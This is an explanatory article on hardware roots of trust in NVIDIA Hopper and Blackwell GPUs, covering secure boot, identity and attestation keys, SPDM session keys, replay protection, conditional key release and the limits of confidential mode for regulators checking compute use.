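# Hardware roots of trust in AI accelerators: secure boot, keys and runtime telemetry

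## What is a hardware root of trust, and why do AI accelerators have one?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the bulk arithmetic of machine learning. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Besides its arithmetic units, such a chip contains much smaller processors that start it up, manage its memory and power, and guard it. Some of these are security processors, which check the software the chip loads, hold secret keys and sign statements about the chip's condition. The hardware root of trust is the component on which every later check depends.

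One program can check another before it runs, but then something has to check the first program, and the chain has to end at a component that people simply trust, called the root of trust. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the industry standard for the security chips in ordinary PCs, describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". Users can learn how a root was built through certificates and expert evaluation, but they cannot catch it misbehaving by watching it, so in practice they rely on the manufacturer's reputation.

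### The cryptography underneath

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-384 produces 384 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a hash that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A device can therefore compare two hashes instead of two large programs.

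A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file m, the signer applies a hash function H and computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns true or false. A valid signature is evidence that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. Signed software can still have bugs, and vendors sometimes find them after signing. For the separate job of encrypting large amounts of data, chips use a faster method, usually the AES cipher, with one secret key that both ends share.

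Someone who receives a public key needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. The signer may have a certificate too, and so on up to a root certificate, which the person checking must already have from a reliable source. The root certificate for NVIDIA's GPUs is NVIDIA's own.

None of this protects the chip if an attacker can swap the first key or the first piece of code, so chip makers fix both in silicon. Read-only memory (ROM) holds code that the factory builds into the circuit. Fuses are tiny elements that the factory can burn once and no software can restore. ROM is the same on every chip of a given design, but fuses can differ from chip to chip, so they suit a secret unique to one device. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100, the data-centre GPU that serves as the main example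 here. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a guide to NVIDIA's internal microcontrollers, requires that the program that establishes the root of trust be immutable and hardwired into ROM. Because the ROM cannot be changed, no update can repair a mistake in it.

### Measuring, storing and reporting

The Trusted Computing Group divides the root of trust into three roles. Measuring means computing the hash of code or configuration, normally before it takes effect. Storing means keeping those hashes where software that runs later cannot overwrite them, and keeping private keys where no software can read them. Reporting means signing the stored hashes so that someone elsewhere can check them, a process called attestation.

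NVIDIA's engineers use the same division. *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, ACM Queue, 2023) describes several measuring components on the H100, one hardware store with room for 64 measurements, and one reporter. The reporter is firmware, meaning software that runs on the accelerator's own internal processors, so it is only as trustworthy as the start-up checks that ran before it.

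Each role can fail in a different way. If the measuring component hashes the wrong thing, the store will preserve a false value and the reporter will sign it. If the store leaks the private key, anyone can sign reports in the chip's name on another computer. If the reporter signs whatever software gives it, an attacker can forge reports without having the key. The PC standard guards against this last failure by letting a dedicated attestation key sign only digests that the security chip itself produced.

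### The parts of a Hopper GPU

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which Blackwell has since succeeded. NVIDIA's chips contain between 10 and 40 small internal processors, depending on their complexity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*, so "the firmware" of a GPU is really a collection of programs. Five components matter most for security:

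- The external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that only some boards carry, controls the flash memory that holds the board's firmware and checks the first of that firmware before the GPU does.
- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from ROM as soon as the GPU has power and must approve other firmware before it runs.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) is the chip's control centre, which initialises it, manages its resources and agrees on encryption keys with the driver, the software through which the rest of the computer uses the GPU.
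- The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and verifies incoming data and commands, and wipes protected memory when its user has finished with it.
- The copy engines move data in and out of the GPU's protected memory, encrypting it on the way out and decrypting and checking it on the way in.

NVIDIA publishes little about what these processors do, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of this list in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and the chip and matching it against the company's patents.

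It is unclear which processor handles attestation. A 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference assigned it to the FSP, while the patents assign it to SEC2. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer said that a partition of the GSP does the signing. He regarded the external controller as the real root because it starts first. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* calls the FSP the GPU's "Internal Root of Trust", which is compatible with his view but emphasizes the FSP rather than the external controller.

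Gu and colleagues consider the split between FSP and SEC2 harmless because a user has to trust both processors anyway. That seems right for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but an outside auditor who wanted to examine the signing code would first have to know which processor runs it.

### From films to tenants' data

Some of these defences predate the AI boom. NVIDIA has authenticated GPU firmware since its Volta generation to prevent anyone from secretly replacing it with an altered version. In Turing and Ampere, the company added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against attackers who disturb the chip electrically to make it skip a check. In Hopper, it added the on-die root of trust and began recording start-up measurements for later attestation.

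The protected memory has a different origin, in film playback. According to Dhanuskodi and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPUs already had a "video protected region", an area of memory for the decrypted frames of commercial films. Any engine that read from the region would fault if it then tried to write outside it, except for a secured display engine, which could send the picture to the screen. In effect, this design kept out the owner of the graphics card, who might want to copy the film.

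When cloud companies began to offer confidential computing, some of the engineers asked whether the same method would work there. Encryption had long protected data on disks and networks, but a program has to work on unencrypted data, and a cloud server's administrator can ordinarily read the memory of the virtual machines on it. AMD and Intel had addressed this for CPUs with confidential virtual machines, which the processor protects from the host, but this protection did not extend to the GPU. NVIDIA's first attempt, on Ampere chips, used SEC2 in place of the display engine. Only SEC2 could both read the protected region and write outside it, and it encrypted everything it wrote outside. This kept data secret, but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from tampering with either. NVIDIA called it Ampere Protected Memory, to avoid promising too much, and tested it with Microsoft in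 a private preview on Azure.

The full version came with the H100. The engineers asked for the hardware features late in the chip's development, and the hardware teams managed to fit them in. NVIDIA released the feature as early access in July 2023. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected memory and most of the chip's control registers, and all data travelling between the CPU and GPU is encrypted. The root of trust lets a remote customer demand a signed report that the chip is genuine and in the right mode before sending it any data. Without such a report, a dishonest host could replace the GPU with an imitation.

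### Four parties and a threat model

Four parties have a stake in such a chip. The vendor designs it, signs its firmware and issues its certificates. The operator owns or runs the machine, with administrator rights over the host and physical access to the hardware. The tenant rents the machine and controls only what runs inside its own virtual machine. The outside verifier never touches the hardware but wants to confirm a claim about how others are using it; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names regulators, treaty bodies and auditors. ("Verifier" alone means anyone who checks a chip's report, and that is often the tenant.)

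One company can fill two of these roles, or be trusted in some respects but not others within a single role. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of cloud machines, assumes that the cloud company will not physically attack the silicon, but treats the host software that company controls as untrusted.

A threat model sets out what a design protects, from whom, and which attacks its designers have decided not to address. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's. It includes software attacks, attempts to reinstall old and vulnerable software, attacks on the cryptography, the replay of recorded messages, and "basic" physical attacks such as a probe on the connection between CPU and GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

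In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker can still control the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), try to rewrite the GPU's firmware, or pull the card out of its slot, but he cannot open the chip package and probe the wiring inside.

Both exclusions make sense for a cloud. An operator can always switch a server off, which interrupts the tenant's service but exposes no secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor, such as confidential virtual machines) that give up resistance to physical attack in order to run with very little overhead. Customers must therefore trust the cloud provider to guard the building, which is why the survey regards confidential cloud services as joint products of the chip vendor and the cloud operator.

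### When the operator is the party under watch

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 to run a diagnostic model on patient records. The chip's performance counters, which record how its hardware is working, could help the cloud company infer what the hospital is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential mode, NVIDIA switches these counters off and limits the server's remote-management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. Gu and colleagues tested what the host could still see by reading the GPU's whole 16-megabyte register space. They found that 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero, and only 1,042 returned something other than zero or an error code.

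The same chip might sit in a data centre whose owner has told a regulator that it only runs finished models and trains no new ones. The regulator would like to check this from telemetry, the measurements a chip reports while it works. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the hardware would have to prevent the owner from stopping the polling of the chip's counters, altering the values that come back, or feeding invented readings into the regulator's channel.

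Confidential mode gives the regulator none of this. It disables the performance counters, and the owner decides whether to turn it on because the host controls it. When the mode is off, the counters work, but the firewalls and encryption that might have stopped the owner from tampering with the readings are off too. The mode protects a tenant from the operator, but here the owner is both. He runs the virtual machine that holds the encryption keys, so the mode would hide his training run from the regulator as effectively as it hides the hospital's records from the cloud operator.

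The attacks that the threat model excludes are also more serious for the regulator. In a denial of service attack, the hospital loses an afternoon, but an owner who wants to conceal something benefits when the chip stops reporting, and the regulator then has to distinguish evasion from a fault such as a broken cable. Physical attack is a greater concern too. A cloud company could lose customers if someone caught it probing their hardware, whereas the owner in this example has a motive to probe his own chip and unlimited time alone with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that trusted execution environments could be adapted to verify, for example, how many arithmetic operations a chip performs over a period. It also warns that their current physical security is not designed for untrusted operators or for use without inspections.

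Some of these protections also apply to the machine's owner. The identity key in the fuses is as hard for an owner to read as for a cloud administrator, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware no matter who owns the machine. Any tamper-resistant telemetry would have to start from those checks, because the firmware that reads the counters could also misreport them.

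## How does the chip check its firmware at start-up?

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU gets some of its firmware from a flash memory chip on the board. The rest comes with the driver package, and the host computer sends it to the GPU when the driver loads. The GPU's operator may be able to change the firmware in both places, so the GPU has to check the firmware before running it. It does this through secure boot, a start-up sequence that begins with code in read-only memory and ends with the firmware of the GSP, the processor that manages the chip. Each later stage runs only if its digital signature is valid.

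### From power-on to a working GPU

At power-on, the FSP runs its boot ROM without waiting for the host's CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The ROM holds only the first part of the FSP's software. The boot ROM authenticates the FSP's firmware, which NVIDIA can update, before running it.

On boards with the external root of trust, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736, that chip checks the same firmware first. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer said that the chip already guards updates to the flash memory, so it made sense to have it authenticate the flash's contents too. It can also report on itself and the flash "out of band", over a management connection that bypasses the host's operating system. The extra check is most useful if the FSP's ROM has a bug. It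 probably doesn't protect against flawed firmware with a genuine NVIDIA signature, because both checks would accept it.

The FSP should be ready by the time the host loads the GPU driver. In NVIDIA's (2026) code for nova-core, an open-source Linux driver, the driver checks a register every 10 milliseconds to see whether the FSP has finished booting, and gives up after five seconds. Once the FSP is ready, the driver has to deliver two more programs: a loader called the FMC, and the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM), the main firmware that manages the chip.

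Gu and colleagues traced the rest of the sequence in NVIDIA's own driver:

1. The driver extracts both programs from their files and puts them in ordinary system memory, which has no protection from the host. It also works out how much GPU memory the firmware will need.
2. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message with the FMC's address and the data for checking it.
3. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies its signature and lets it run.
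4. The FMC sets aside memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies that program as well.
5. The FMC points the GSP at the first instruction of GSP-RM, and the GSP starts work.

In steps 3 and 4, the FSP copies the program before checking it. If it checked the program in system memory and then copied it, a malicious host could swap the program between the check and the copy.

The driver supplies the files, but the FSP does not have to trust it. If a malicious driver withholds or corrupts the files, the GPU will not start. This is denial of service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

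The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", after NVIDIA's older family of internal processors, while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". The second name fits better because the program is the first part of the GSP's software that NVIDIA can change after the chip leaves the factory.

### The chain-of-trust message

The kernel documentation lists the main contents of the message:

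- the address of the FMC image in system memory
- a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key and an RSA-3K signature (RSA is a widely used signature scheme, and 3K refers to its 3,072-bit keys)
- the position and size of a region of GPU memory reserved for firmware services
- the address of the settings with which the GSP should start.

The driver takes the hash, key and signature from the FMC file. Another file in the nova-core driver allots 48 bytes to the hash and up to 384 bytes each to the key and the signature (NVIDIA, 2026). The message also carries a version number for its format, which is 1 for Hopper and 2 for Blackwell (Hubbard, 2026, *select FSP Chain of Trust version*). This number does not indicate the age of the firmware. When the FSP finishes, it returns an error code, and the driver abandons the boot if the code is not zero.

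NVIDIA's signature cannot cover the addresses and sizes in the message, because the driver works them out on each machine. The FSP and the FMC must safely handle whatever values the host supplies, and a bug in that handling could give an attacker access even if the signature is valid.

The host supplies the public key, although the check is supposed to guard against the host. The kernel documentation describes the FSP as verifying the signature "against the provided public key and hash". On its own, that check would not stop an operator from running his own FMC. He could generate a new pair of RSA keys on any laptop, hash his program, sign the hash with the new private key and put the new public key in the message. The program would pass, because the check shows only that the hash is correct and that whoever signed it holds the private key matching the public key in the message.

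The key becomes evidence only if the FSP compares it with something the operator cannot change. Chip designers commonly put a hash of the vendor's public key in ROM or fuses, since a hash takes up less room than the key. Call the FMC image m, the supplied hash h, the supplied public key pk and the signature s, and let K be the value fixed in the chip. A complete check then has three parts:

- H(pk) = K
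- H(m) = h
- Verify(pk, h, s) = true

The first part confirms that the key is NVIDIA's, the second that the hash matches the image the FSP has just copied, and the third that NVIDIA signed this hash. If the FSP skipped any of them, the operator could get it to accept his own program. Without the second, for example, he could send the hash and signature of a genuine FMC with an altered image.

This account, including the comparison with K, is inferred from how such checks generally work. The kernel documentation does not describe the comparison, and the FSP might instead hold NVIDIA's whole key and ignore the one in the message. But if the chip accepts only firmware from NVIDIA, as Gu and colleagues report, it must contain K or something like it.

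### One changed byte, then an old version

An operator who wants to run his own firmware on an H100 might change one byte of the FMC file to try to disable the check on GSP-RM. If he leaves the rest of the message alone, the FSP hashes the altered image and finds that the result does not match the supplied hash. If he corrects the hash, NVIDIA's signature is not valid for the new hash. If he signs the new hash himself, his public key fails the comparison with the value in the chip. In each case, the FSP returns an error, and the GPU stays unusable until he loads a genuine file. If he changed a byte of GSP-RM instead, the genuine FMC would start and then reject it.

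So he instead finds an old release of the firmware with a known flaw that lets the host take control of it. Because this firmware comes with the driver, he may only have to install an older driver. NVIDIA signed the release when it was current, and he has not altered it, so the hash, key and signature checks all pass.

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a guide for its automotive chips, describes the same problem. Obsolete programs still have the credentials to pass secure boot, so the chip has to check their version as well. Engineers call this rollback protection. In a typical scheme, each image contains a version number v inside the part that the vendor signs, and the chip stores a minimum version. The image runs only if

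v ≥ v_min

The operator cannot raise the firmware's version number, v, without invalidating the signature. If the chip keeps the minimum version, v_min, in fuses, the operator cannot lower that either. If the flawed release is version 5, the chip will reject it only if NVIDIA has raised the minimum to at least 6. Vendors have reasons to raise the minimum sparingly, since a chip has a limited number of fuses and raising the minimum can prevent customers from going back to an older release if a new one breaks something.

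It is less clear how far NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do this. With Turing and Ampere, NVIDIA added a way to revoke old firmware. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, covers a program that runs during the Ampere boot. It shows an image with several RSA-3K signatures and a field for their versions. That layout would suit a chip that accepts only signatures of a certain version or later, although the page does not explain what the field is for.

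The best evidence on whether Hopper blocks older firmware is a note in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. If customers use confidential computing with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for HGX, NVIDIA's multi-GPU server platform, going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it. The note is also about the HGX firmware package, so it may not apply to the FMC and GSP-RM, which usually come with the driver.

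Measured boot, which NVIDIA added in Hopper, records hashes at start-up. It does not stop any firmware from running, but if the flawed release passes the signature check, measured boot still records its hash. The protection depends on a verifier requesting a signed report and comparing the hash with NVIDIA's reference measurements, the signed list of hashes that genuine firmware should produce. A verifier that requires a recent release can then refuse to deal with the chip.

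| Mechanism, used alone | One byte changed | Old release, validly signed |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Does not run | Runs |
| Version check | Runs if the version number still passes | Does not run if it is below the minimum |
| Measured boot | Runs and leaves an unknown hash in the record | Runs and leaves the old release's hash in the record |

All of these mechanisms can fail if their code has a bug or if an attacker disturbs the chip electrically during the check.

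### The longer sequence on Ampere

Ampere GPUs boot through several Falcon processors instead of an FSP, and the host's driver has to direct them one after another. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Falcon programs run at different levels of privilege. "Heavy Secure" programs can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies their signatures. "Light Secure" programs have fewer privileges, and a Heavy Secure program on another Falcon has to verify and load them.

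The first program in the sequence is FWSEC, a Heavy Secure program that NVIDIA stores with the card's start-up firmware. It runs on the GSP after a reset, before the driver loads, and it verifies and loads firmware for other internal processors. It also clears the GPU's memory. The driver later extracts FWSEC and runs it again with a different command to isolate a region of memory for power-management data. Next, the driver loads a program called Booter onto SEC2, where the boot ROM verifies it. Booter then verifies GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP.

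SEC2 also needs its own operating system, which is Light Secure code. The CPU cannot load this code, and neither can GSP-RM, because GSP-RM is itself Light Secure. NVIDIA solves this by having the driver interrupt the GSP and make it briefly run a Heavy Secure program that loads the operating system onto SEC2. The GSP then goes back to running GSP-RM.

Even driver developers can lose track of this order. Zhi Wang submitted the kernel's description of the boot in June 2026. Courbot (2026), in *add FSP and PRC protocol documentation*, asked whether the first Ampere stage in that description should name the GSP instead of SEC2. Wang replied that the stage was SEC2's boot ROM, and that he had left out the FWSEC memory step, which belongs just before Booter.

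On Hopper, the driver instead sends one message to the FSP. The message gives the position of the protected memory region, which the driver no longer has to run FWSEC to create. As on Ampere, a boot ROM verifies the first program, and that program verifies the next. But the host manages fewer steps, and there are fewer handovers where a mistake could let unsigned code in.

### Does SEC2 help to boot Blackwell?

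According to the Linux kernel documentation and NVIDIA's comments in the nova-core code, SEC2 is not involved in this process on Hopper or Blackwell. SEC2 does run on Hopper, but it comes after the GSP in the chain of trust, according to the NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread.

Gu and colleagues found that, from Blackwell onwards, NVIDIA's own driver contains code that can start the GSP through SEC2, in much the same way as through the FSP. They suggest that NVIDIA is moving the early stages of trust into SEC2.

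At least one Blackwell product, a small desktop AI computer called the DGX Spark, seems to use this route. In another NVIDIA forum thread, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, an owner posted the log of a GPU that no longer started. According to the log, the driver stopped in a function for a chip labelled GB20B, SEC2's secure boot timed out, and the driver could not initialise the GSP firmware.

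The two accounts may describe different chips. Hubbard's change to nova-core includes FSP files for two Blackwell designs, GB100 and GB202, and the chip in the DGX Spark may boot differently. If so, the kernel documentation is right about the larger chips but too general in applying its description to all of Blackwell. This is a guess, and the log of one broken desktop machine is weak evidence about data-centre GPUs. Someone auditing a Blackwell server would need to find out which processor checked the GSP's firmware. The kernel documentation does not cover Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, so the same sequence may not apply there.

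The DGX Spark owner also ran into the host computer's secure boot. NVIDIA asked him to run a diagnostic tool, but the host rejected the tool's driver because it lacked an acceptable signature. The host's secure boot checks software that runs on the CPU, and turning it off does not turn off the GPU's secure boot, which checks firmware inside the GPU.

### Configuration settings

Signed firmware can still run in different modes, and the FSP holds the settings that select them. NVIDIA calls these settings "knobs", and the system for reading and changing them is Product Reconfiguration Control. The Linux kernel documentation gives four examples:

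- confidential-computing mode
- error correction for the GPU's memory
- the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs
- vGPU mode, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU.

Software can change a knob without updating any firmware. It sends the FSP a message with the same kind of header as the chain-of-trust message, followed by the knob's number. The nova-core driver, for example, reads the vGPU knob early in the boot, before it loads any firmware, so that it can prepare for the right mode.

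Each knob has two values. The active value applies until the next boot. The persistent value is stored in the InfoROM, which is storage on the card that software can rewrite, and takes effect on later boots. If an administrator turns on confidential mode at noon and resets the GPU at six, the persistent value is "on" and the active value is "off" between those times. A program that read only the persistent value during that period would wrongly report that the GPU was already protecting its data.

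Gu and colleagues also found that a change to confidential mode takes effect only at the next reset, although they attribute the switch to SEC2 instead of the FSP, based on NVIDIA's patents. The delay protects tenants, because turning the mode off in the middle of a job would disable the firewall while the tenant's data was still in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues say that during the reset, SEC2 deletes the encryption keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the machine can access it.

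The operator can still set the wrong mode before the tenant starts using the chip. Secure boot does not prevent this, because "on" and "off" are both legitimate settings and the firmware's signature is valid in both. The tenant has to check the mode in the chip's signed report, whose measurements can cover configuration as well as firmware.

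## Which keys does the chip hold, and how does it protect them?

To sign a report about its mode and firmware, the chip needs a private key that its operator cannot copy. An H100 has one identity key for life. It derives a second key, for signing reports, from the firmware it has loaded and a secret in its fuses. It also agrees on new encryption keys with the driver at the start of each session.

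### The device identity key

Each H100's fuses hold the private key of a 384-bit key pair for elliptic-curve cryptography, a signature method that needs much shorter keys than RSA. NVIDIA says it keeps the public key so that it can issue a certificate for that chip.

Gu and colleagues report that, in NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can access the private key, so the driver and the chip's other processors cannot read it. The certificate, however, is tied to the GSP's boot ROM, so it is unclear how SEC2 and the GSP divide the work, as it is for attestation in general.

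Because fuses are permanent, neither the operator nor NVIDIA can replace the key. If it leaks, NVIDIA can only revoke the certificate. The key's secrecy depends on how hard it is to read the fuses with laboratory equipment and on the factory having kept no copy. An outsider cannot tell whether the factory kept one by examining the chip.

### How firmware changes the attestation key

The H100 signs its reports with a private attestation key rather than its identity key, because the identity key stays the same whatever firmware is running. The chip derives the attestation key pair from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the public attestation key.

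This closely resembles DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a Trusted Computing Group standard for building a device's identity out of a hardware secret and its software. At each stage of the boot, a DICE device calculates

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next code)

A key derivation function (KDF) always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly recover the secret from the output. The hardware holds the first secret, S₀. Each stage passes the next secret to the stage after it, then erases its own secret or locks it until the chip restarts.

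With the FMC and GSP-RM as the two stages, the calculation would be:

- S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(FMC))
- S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(GSP-RM))

Suppose the KDF multiplied its two inputs and kept the remainder after dividing by 101. (A real one uses far larger numbers and can't be reversed as this one can.) If S₀ is 37, the hash of the FMC is 12 and the hash of GSP-RM is 25, then S₁ is 40 and S₂ is 91. If someone alters the FMC so that its hash becomes 13, S₁ becomes 77 and S₂ becomes 6, even though GSP-RM hasn't changed. The device seeds its attestation key pair with the last secret, so it gets the same pair after every restart until the firmware changes.

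This limits the damage from a flawed release. Suppose an old FMC has a bug that lets the host read S₁. An attacker can then calculate the attestation key for that release, but not the key for the patched release, because that requires S₀, which the boot ROM locked before the old FMC started. If the chip used one attestation key for all firmware, the attacker could steal it through the old release and sign reports that claimed to come from the new one.

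For this to work, the certificate must also identify the firmware the key belongs to. Otherwise the attacker could use the old release's key, which is still valid, to sign a list of the new release's hashes. DICE certificates commonly include this information, but Gu and colleagues do not report whether NVIDIA's do, whether NVIDIA follows DICE, or exactly which firmware goes into the calculation. Their account of the boot suggests that the FMC does. If it is the only firmware included, a different version of GSP-RM would leave the attestation key unchanged, and a verifier would have to spot the difference in the reported measurements.

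### The SPDM handshake

The attestation key signs reports but does not encrypt data. For encryption, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GSP agree on session keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for identifying a hardware device and opening a secure channel to it. The driver makes the requests, and the GSP responds.

Their messages pass through memory that the host can read, so neither side can simply send the other a key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange instead, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. It works like this, with unrealistically small numbers:

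1. Both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23.
2. The driver picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17.
3. The GSP picks a secret number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10.
4. The driver raises 10 to the power of 7, the GSP raises 17 to the power of 3, and both take the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 14.

The host has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, but not 14. It could find 14 here by trying every possible secret number, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

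A malicious host could still carry out one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt everything that passes between them. SPDM guards against this by letting the device sign a record of the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. The host does not have that key, so the driver would notice the substitution.

The shared number serves as a master secret, from which the driver and the GPU derive all their session keys. Gu and colleagues found 44 of them on an H100:

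| Processor | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands from the driver and replies to it | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers to and from the CPU | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Data and commands from applications and from the operating system's kernel | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, with four keys for each of eight engines | 32 |

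Each copy engine has one pair of keys for applications and another for the kernel, and each pair has separate keys for incoming and outgoing data. If an application leaks its keys, the kernel's transfers stay secret. Separate keys for each direction also stop an attacker from sending a message back to the side that wrote it and passing it off as a reply.

On the H100, SEC2 has keys only for what it receives. It cannot encrypt, as it could in the Ampere prototype, so the signals it sends when a task finishes travel to the CPU unprotected. One of its two memory-wiping keys is unused so far. Earlier drivers had no special keys for wiping and signed those commands with a kernel key.

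All of these keys protect data moving between the CPU and the GPU. Once data arrives, the H100 decrypts it and keeps it unencrypted in the memory inside its package, which NVIDIA considers secure against "everyday physical attack tools".

### Counters against replay

An attacker who cannot read an encrypted message might still record it and send it again. If the message contained a command to overwrite a block of GPU memory, for instance, resending it could destroy newer data.

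NVIDIA encrypts the traffic with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key. Besides the key and the message, AES-GCM takes a 96-bit number called an initialisation vector (IV). It produces the encrypted message and a short tag, which the receiver recalculates to check that nobody has changed anything. Each end keeps a counter, uses it as the IV and increases it by one after every message.

Suppose both counters are at 500 when the driver sends a command. The GPU decrypts it with IV 500, finds that the tag matches and advances its counter to 501. When the attacker sends the recorded command, the GPU tries to decrypt it with IV 501, because it uses its own counter and ignores any IV sent with the message. The tag does not match, so the GPU rejects the command. The same check detects a missing message, because the next one to arrive would have been encrypted with a later IV than the GPU expects.

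The sender must never use the same IV twice with one key, because reuse can reveal information about both messages and help an attacker forge others. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's software replaces the key automatically when the IVs run out. This should never happen, because there are 2⁹⁶ IVs, and using them all at a billion messages a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

In its release notes for driver 580, NVIDIA (2025) warns that an application in the Hopper multi-GPU mode will crash if it runs out of IVs. IVs can run out probably because only some of their 96 bits count messages, while the others identify the channel. Gu and colleagues found that channels on the same copy engine share keys but keep their own counters, so something has to stop two channels from using the same IV.

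According to the release notes, NVIDIA did not support automatic key replacement in Hopper's multi-GPU mode or Blackwell's single-GPU mode as of that August 2025 release. To get new keys in the multi-GPU mode, a tenant had to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. The longer a job runs without new keys, the more data encrypted with the same key an eavesdropper can collect.

### When the chip erases its keys

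The session keys disappear at a reset, when the tenant's virtual machine shuts down, or when the driver unloads. The driver normally unloads when no program is using the GPU. The GPU then will not start another SPDM session until a reset has wiped its memory, according to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025). Without this rule, a new driver could negotiate its own keys and read any data the previous driver left in the GPU's memory. To avoid resets between jobs, NVIDIA recommends running a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

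Someone who extracted the chip's long-lived identity key years later could impersonate the chip, but could not use the key to decrypt previously recorded traffic. Decryption would require the secret numbers from the original Diffie-Hellman exchange, which are new each time and are gone once both sides erase them.

### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

In confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software does this after a successful check, but users can also do it by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes. This is reasonable when users are protecting their own data. It doesn't help a company that wants to run its model on a customer's servers without letting the customer copy the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), because the customer could mark the GPU as ready without checking anything.

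The company can instead encrypt the weights and withhold the key until it has seen a valid report. This is called conditional key release, and a typical version works as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights with a key K, gives the customer the encrypted file and keeps K on its own key server.
2. The customer starts a confidential virtual machine containing the company's software. The software creates a temporary key pair and asks the server for K.
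3. The server sends back a random number.
4. The software obtains signed reports from the CPU and the GPU, both of which include the random number. The CPU's report also includes a hash of the temporary public key.
5. The server checks that both chips are genuine, that confidential mode is on, and that the firmware and software are versions the company has approved.
6. The server encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends it. The software decrypts K, then the weights, and passes the weights to the GPU under the session keys.

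The random number prevents the customer from submitting an old report. The hash of the public key prevents him from substituting his own key to obtain K. The server needs the CPU's report because K and the decrypted weights are in the virtual machine's memory before they reach the GPU. A genuine GPU in confidential mode would not protect them if the customer could read that memory, or if the approved software let him log in as an administrator.

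The server cannot take K back after sending it. If the company later discovers a flaw in the firmware, a machine that is already running will keep running. But the machine loses K when it restarts and must request it again, and the server can then deny the request.

### What protects eight GPUs working together

NVIDIA's documentation shows that confidential computing can protect several GPUs working together, although the protection on Hopper has a significant gap. Some policy papers from 2026 incorrectly describe multi-GPU protection as impossible.

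Large models need this protection because they often do not fit in one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A typical server divides the work among eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink through four switch chips. Someone who could tap those links might read or alter the data even if all traffic with the CPU was encrypted.

In principle, the GPUs could encrypt this traffic themselves. Gu and colleagues describe how each pair would share keys. The sender would put encrypted data in a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy and decrypt it. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs and exchange data constantly, so the overhead could be high.

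On Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs over PCIe, the server's standard internal connection, but not data travelling between GPUs over NVLink. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode also extends attestation to the switches, so a tenant can check their configuration as well as the GPUs'.

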